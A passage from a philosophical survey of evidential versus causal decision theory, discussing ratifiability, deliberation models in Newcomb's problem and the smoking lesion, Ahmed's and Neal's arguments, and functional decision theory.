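Maximizing V at the second stage selects Act 2, which Weirich also considers the rational choice. Harper's rule instead maximizes *causal* expected utility, using the agent's probabilities just before she acts. If she is then 90% confident that the demon has predicted Act 1, that act is worth 0.9 and Act 2 only 0.2, so the rule selects Act 1, which has the smaller prize. Weirich objects that those probabilities are out of date once she has decided. EDT and CDT can therefore still disagree even when every act under consideration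 is ratifiable.

### Whether the rule avoids causality

Jeffrey wanted a decision theory that made no use of causal notions. His definition contains none explicitly, and Sobel describes decisions as the only new primitive. But Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argues that Jeffrey left the definition informal and that a precise one needs states outside the agent's influence. Skyrms does without separate decisions. His definition takes the probability of each state given A and uses it to evaluate B:

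U(B | A) = P(S₁ | A) × D(B & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × D(B & S₂)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every B. If the states are passing and failing, not studying for an exam is ratifiable, so the student in the earlier example must first recognize that studying affects whether he passes. Skyrms observes that once an agent has identified states she can't influence, the simplest course is to maximize U, as CDT recommends.

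Jeffrey's own version gives the right answer for the student without such states, because a student who somehow studied after deciding not to would still be more likely to pass. It still relies on causal judgment, because the agent has to believe that slips between decision and act are unrelated to the state, and her reason for believing this will normally be causal. An evidentialist could reply that only her probabilities matter, not her reasons for them. But then the probabilities in van Fraassen's variant are as acceptable as any others, and Jeffrey had no evidential ground for insisting that the prisoner should confess.

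Joyce argued in 2007 that Jeffrey's worries about ratificationism weren't compelling, but that valid ratificationist arguments implicitly presuppose CDT. *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs* (Shin 1991) is more favorable to Jeffrey, showing that his theory and CDT coincide under certain restrictions on the agent's beliefs. But the reconstruction uses beliefs about what would happen if things were otherwise, which are close to what Stalnaker and Gibbard and Harper used to formulate CDT.

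Ratifiability has had more success outside the defense of EDT. Many causal theorists adopted it, and Skyrms connects it to equilibrium in game theory, where no player would gain by changing their choice, given what that choice reveals about the other players. Not everyone thinks ratifiability gives an agent reasons to act. In *Ratifiability and stability* (1988), Rabinowicz withdrew his earlier view that it should carry at least some weight.

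### Jeffrey's later view: no real decision

After giving up ratificationism as a solution, Jeffrey concluded that Newcomb problems aren't genuine decisions. In *Decision* he argues that someone making a genuine decision expects the probability of each state given each act to stay fixed while she deliberates. The probabilities of the states should change only because the probabilities of her acts do.

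Fisher's smoker doesn't satisfy this condition. In Jeffrey's example, people with a bad version of a gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer. For people with the good version, the figures are 50% and 1%. These figures stay fixed. The smoker initially thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad version, so she considers cancer more likely if she continues than if she quits. That difference disappears as she becomes certain which version she has, because both probabilities approach 20% if it is the bad one and 1% if it is the good one. She prefers to continue in either case. But she also believes that her genes have committed her to a 90% or a 50% chance of continuing. If so, Jeffrey says, she has no decision left to make and can only find out which chance is hers.

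Jeffrey thought that Newcomb's problem, too, supplies too much information. Suppose the agent believes that the predictor correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and that 90% of the people it expects to take one box do so. These figures imply that half of all agents take one box. If she applies them to herself and holds them fixed, her probability of one-boxing must stay at one half, so she can never make up her mind. Jeffrey compared such problems to Escher's endless staircase, in which each step looks possible but the whole staircase is impossible.

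Joyce replied, also in 2007, that an agent's beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts. Making up her mind gives her evidence about what she will do, and this evidence can outweigh any earlier correlation. A smoker who knows that half the people with her genes keep smoking can still become certain that she will quit, because she has decided to. On this view she faces a real choice, and Newcomb problems remain counterexamples to EDT. This seems the better account, at least of the original two-box problem. Jeffrey himself found that problem harder to explain away than the smoking case, since an agent can surely choose to take one box or both.

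## Newcomb's problem: can an evidential reasoner smoke and still take one box?

Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to permit smoking, and they accepted that the same reasoning leads to taking both boxes. A predictor who can forecast a choice must have detected something about the agent that leads her to make it. Eells's argument then implies that, if she is rational, knowing her own beliefs and desires screens off her choice from the prediction. Huttegger imagines an agent who feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether she feels it, taking one box is no further evidence of the million, so she may as well take both boxes and get the extra $1,000.

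But her self-knowledge has to be very thorough. With the standard payoffs:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × [P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes)] − $1,000

One-boxing therefore has the higher value whenever it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, a tenth of the threshold in the smoking example. Khan derives the general threshold as the sum in the transparent box divided by the sum that may be in the opaque one. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the probability of the million is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. Knowing her own mind must remove all but about an eight-hundredth of the gap between these probabilities for two-boxing to have the higher value.

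### Three models of deliberation

In his original argument, Eells assumed that the agent already has self-knowledge. In 1982 Skyrms asked what happens if she acquires it by deliberating. In his model, she works out which act currently has the higher evidential value and becomes more confident that she will choose it. As her confidence grows, she learns about her inclinations, and the gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing narrows. The gap reaches zero when she is certain what she will do.

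Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is her probability of taking both boxes. She starts evenly undecided, so the gap is 0.8 and one-boxing looks far better. p therefore falls until it reaches about 0.0003, where the gap is only 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. If p fell any further, two-boxing would look better and p would rise again, so she stays there, in Skyrms's words "almost sure that one box is the way to go". She ends up two-boxing only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will. Because the acts have equal value where she gets stuck, EDT arguably permits either, whereas CDT never permits one-boxing.

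Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which agents feel some urgency to decide, and so avoid indecision in the later stages of deliberation. He argued that they would end up taking both boxes. Huttegger objects that impatience isn't part of an agent's preferences about the boxes, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency by itself favors two boxes over one. This second objection seems more damaging, since someone in a hurry who is 99.97% sure of taking one box will presumably take one box.

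Huttegger's 2023 model keeps Skyrms's rule that confidence moves toward the act with the higher value. But the gap now shrinks because the agent keeps reflecting, however close she is to a decision. If the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection, she leans more and more toward one box for nine rounds. In the tenth, the gap falls below 0.001, two-boxing becomes the better act, and she moves toward it until she is certain. Skyrms's agent stops when the two acts have equal value. Huttegger sees no reason for the agent to stop there, because her choice and the prediction are still correlated and she may have more to learn.

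The model assumes that reflection will eventually remove nearly all of the correlation. Huttegger allows an exception for an agent who believes that hidden factors influence her choice and that the predictor knows about them. However well she knows her beliefs and desires, her choice remains evidence of the prediction, and she may end up taking one box. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting with "integrity", meaning purely on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts, and he considers this an uncomfortable position. But it may not be unusual, since anyone who trusts the predictor's record more than her own introspection is in it, and Newcomb's problem more or less requires that trust.

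Khan applies Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where no act is dominant, and finds that the agreement with CDT is fragile. In Newcomb's problem, the better act depends on the *difference* between two conditional probabilities, which reflection reduces. In Death in Damascus, it depends on their *sum*. If survival adds 10 to the agent's utility and fleeing subtracts 1, staying is better when P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and P(Death in Aleppo | flee) add up to more than 0.9, and fleeing is better when they add up to less. Khan thinks the two probabilities most plausibly approach each other at the same rate. Their sum then stays constant, so the agent's starting beliefs determine her choice. If she starts with 0.01 and 0.99, she becomes certain that she will stay. If she starts with 0.01 and 0.85, she becomes certain that she will flee.

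By contrast, a causal theorist who deliberates as Joyce describes ends up slightly less than half inclined to flee. Huttegger's agent reaches that point only if her confidence and her self-knowledge change at exactly the right relative speeds. Her final beliefs are also odd. In the first example, she is certain that she will stay in Damascus, yet she thinks there is an even chance that Death, who is almost never wrong, will look for her in Aleppo.

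### Smoking and one-boxing under the same rule

Ahmed defends both smoking and one-boxing without revising EDT, because he thinks the evidence differs between the two cases. The smoker's craving screens off her choice from the lesion, but the person choosing between the boxes has no comparable evidence. In a passage that Neal quotes, Ahmed says that anyone facing the problem has "no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him" from everyone else who ever faces it. If the predictor is right about 90% of those people, including the ones who examined their motives carefully, then she should be 90% confident that it is right about her. Neal makes this part of the definition of the problem by stipulating that nothing the agent knows, including how her deliberation is going, may change her probability that the prediction matches her choice.

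*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* gives an example that suggests how a prediction could stay accurate despite so much self-knowledge. You have taken a pill that prevents you from forming new memories for a few minutes. An experimenter tells you that you faced the same two boxes yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that the opaque box now holds money only if you took just one box then. You have watched the experimenter correctly predict many other people's choices this way. You only have to think that you reason in much the same way on both days, and you don't have to suspect any hidden influence on your choice. Even if you know exactly what you believe and want, you can't tell what you did yesterday until you have finished reasoning today.

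Ahmed's positive case for one-boxing includes the familiar point that one-boxers end up richer. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a review of Ahmed's book of that name, describes another argument, a case called Betting on the Past. Alice must accept one of two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take the second bet:

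| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Alice is confident that her choice is both free and determined by the past. If she takes the second bet, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes the first, P is false and she loses $1. Under CDT she should take the first bet, because it is better by $9 whether or not P is true. Ahmed thinks the second bet is plainly the sensible choice. Causal theorists reply that if P is false, she would have lost even more on the second bet.

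Neither side can settle this by appealing to dominance, because they disagree about when the principle applies. Causal theorists require only that the act not influence the states, while Ahmed also requires that it not be evidence about them. But causal theorists can argue without dominance that a one-boxer knew she would have been $1,000 better off taking both boxes. Ahmed answers with a two-stage problem, Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

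If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, both theories recommend betting that it was right. An agent who takes both boxes and makes that bet gets $25 whatever the prediction was. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong would have earned her $75 for certain. So a follower of CDT can also know that she could have done better. Neal points out that EDT is open to the same complaint. Ahmed acknowledges this, but he only wants to show that the complaint doesn't favor CDT. Weirich replies that a person directly controls only the choice in front of her, so a principle for single choices need not extend to sequences.

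### A lesion that self-knowledge doesn't screen off

Ahmed's combination of smoking and one-boxing depends on a difference in evidence between the lesion and the boxes. To remove that difference, suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers have the lesion, even among people who share everything the agent knows about herself. Her cravings and other self-knowledge then don't weaken the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Smoking is worth −79 and abstaining −20, as in the original calculation, so EDT recommends abstaining here, even though it permits smoking in the ordinary lesion case.

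Ahmed would deny that a realistic lesion could behave like this. If he is right, nobody will ever need the advice to abstain. An evidentialist could also accept that advice. Most of us probably picture a lesion that works through cravings, and we may be less confident that the agent should smoke if the lesion still tracks her choice after she has allowed for everything she knows. Causal theorists answer that smoking is still harmless, and that this was the reason to smoke in the first place.

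Neal objects to EDT with a version in which the lesion affects people's choice of decision rule, and the agent can pay a small fee to find out whether she has it. Knowing the result has no value in itself, and she will smoke whatever it is. Neal thinks that EDT nevertheless recommends paying, which he considers clearly irrational. The figures above show why it might. Only followers of EDT would pay, so suppose that paying is as good a sign as abstaining that she doesn't have the lesion. Then paying and afterward smoking is worth 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19, minus the fee, against −20 for abstaining. She would pay anything less than 1 for a result that won't change what she does. Ahmed replies to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem that the agent faces different problems before and after the test, because her act is a symptom only before it. That makes her consistent, but it doesn't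 make the fee seem worth paying.

Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) presents a case against EDT that involves neither a lesion nor a predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. When it is red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin, and then his captors erase his memory of the round. He is sure that he decides the same way every time. He now sees red. If he doesn't pay, the probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he may be in the second round looking at a light that he rigged himself, so red is weaker evidence of tails and the probability is lower. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying has no effect on whether he is tortured.

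This looks like a clear mistake, and knowing his own desires wouldn't help John avoid it. However, the calculation depends on how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in, which is disputed. On one view that Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, paying doesn't lower the probability of torture.

### Neal's route from the lesion to two boxes

Neal believes that anyone who would smoke should also take both boxes, and links the two cases through an "impersonal" Newcomb problem. Here the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. If most people in the population would take one box, every opaque box contains the million, and otherwise every one is empty. Suppose the agent knows that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, considers the two equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do is:

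(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, it is 0.2 if she takes both. One-boxing then has an evidential value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000, so EDT favors one-boxing, as it does in the standard problem.

The argument that one-boxers end up richer is weak here. In any population, either everybody's opaque box is full or nobody's is, and the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. An evidentialist can reply that the agent doesn't know which population she belongs to, and that one-boxers do better on average across the two possibilities. But that is only because more of them live in the population with full boxes, and taking one box doesn't change which population she is in.

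Neal then considers a predictor who sorts people into categories using ordinary information. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might use church membership, library loans or bowling scores and be right 80% of the time. Many things could explain the accuracy, and the agent can't list them all. Neal argues that if she knew exactly how her choice and the prediction were connected, it would be as clear that she should take both boxes as it is that she should smoke. Since that holds for every possible connection, she should take both boxes even without knowing which connection is real. He suspects that people take one box because the causes are so obscure, and he calls this "quasi-magical thinking", a term from the psychologists Shafir and Tversky.

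That last step is dominance reasoning again, and Ahmed would reject it for the usual reason. Once the agent knows the connection and where she stands in it, her choice is no longer evidence of anything, so of course she should then take both boxes. Neal's chain also starts from a lesion that affects the decision rule, where an evidentialist may already refuse to smoke. The chain is more effective against people who smoke on causal grounds and take one box because one-boxers get rich.

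Neal's charge that Ahmed is inconsistent is harder to answer. In Ahmed's discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners share a chancy mechanism of deliberation. Even if one of them knows her beliefs, desires and inclinations at every stage, she doesn't know the mechanism's outcome until she decides. Her decision is therefore still evidence about the other prisoner, and the tickle defense fails. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts this but rules out a lesion that works through the decision rule. Ahmed rules it out because some smokers wouldn't know of the correlation, but that reason applies no better to Neal's story than to the prisoners. Ahmed probably has to allow both cases, and so accept that an evidential reasoner would abstain from smoking in Neal's.

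Neal makes an exception for predictors that are almost never wrong. He argues that nobody could reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% without simulating the chooser's thoughts in detail. If such a simulation would be conscious, as Neal assumes, the agent can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box costs $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. Assuming that she cares about the real person and gives each possibility a probability of one half, the causal expected gain from one-boxing is:

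0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT and EDT then both recommend taking one box, so the intuition that one should take one box when the predictor is nearly perfect gives EDT less support. If the simulation wouldn't be conscious, the agent knows that she is real, and Neal would recommend that she take both boxes.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend smoking and taking one box, but they use functional decision theory (FDT) rather than EDT. In FDT, the agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A predictor with an accurate model of her is in effect computing the same function. They compare the two to well-made calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. So when the agent supposes that her function's output is "one box", she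 also supposes that the predictor foresaw it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The lesion doesn't compute her function, so she gives cancer the same probability whether she supposes that she smokes or abstains, and smoking is better.

To show that the two problems differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a follower of CDT two binding commitments. Before the predictor makes its forecast, she would gladly commit to one-boxing, because that would make the million more likely. But she would refuse to commit to not smoking, even before any cancer had spread, because that wouldn't improve her chances of survival.

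A similar contrast appears when Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which theory a policymaker should teach to a whole population. In the lesion case, CDT does better than EDT if people's beliefs are accurate. In Newcomb's problem with the standard payoffs, EDT does better if teaching it instead of CDT lowers the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by more than 0.001. If the predictor relies only on facts that teaching can't change, such as age and sex, CDT does better there too. Causal theorists can accept all of this. Weirich notes that they generally grant that it can be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, but still consider one-boxing itself irrational.

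FDT can recommend both smoking and one-boxing even where self-knowledge fails to screen off the lesion, which EDT can't do. But FDT gives up the idea of choosing the act that would be the best news. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that its formula looks just like CDT's and differs only in what counts as outside the agent's influence. They conclude that one-boxing alone doesn't show that a theory recommends managing the news, as David Lewis accused EDT of doing. In their torture case, FDT and CDT both recommend that John keep his dollar.

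Yudkowsky and Soares also expect causal theorists to object that FDT relies on the wrong counterfactuals, or claims about what would happen if the agent chose differently. Suppose the million is already in the box. An agent following FDT evaluates two-boxing by imagining that the box would probably be empty, but if she reached for both boxes now, the money would still be there. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that she can't hold the prediction fixed while changing the output it depends on, any more than she can imagine two identical calculators giving different answers to the same sum. This reply makes sense if the predictor models her reasoning, but it is less clear why it should apply if the predictor relies on her bowling scores. In that case, FDT may well recommend taking both boxes.
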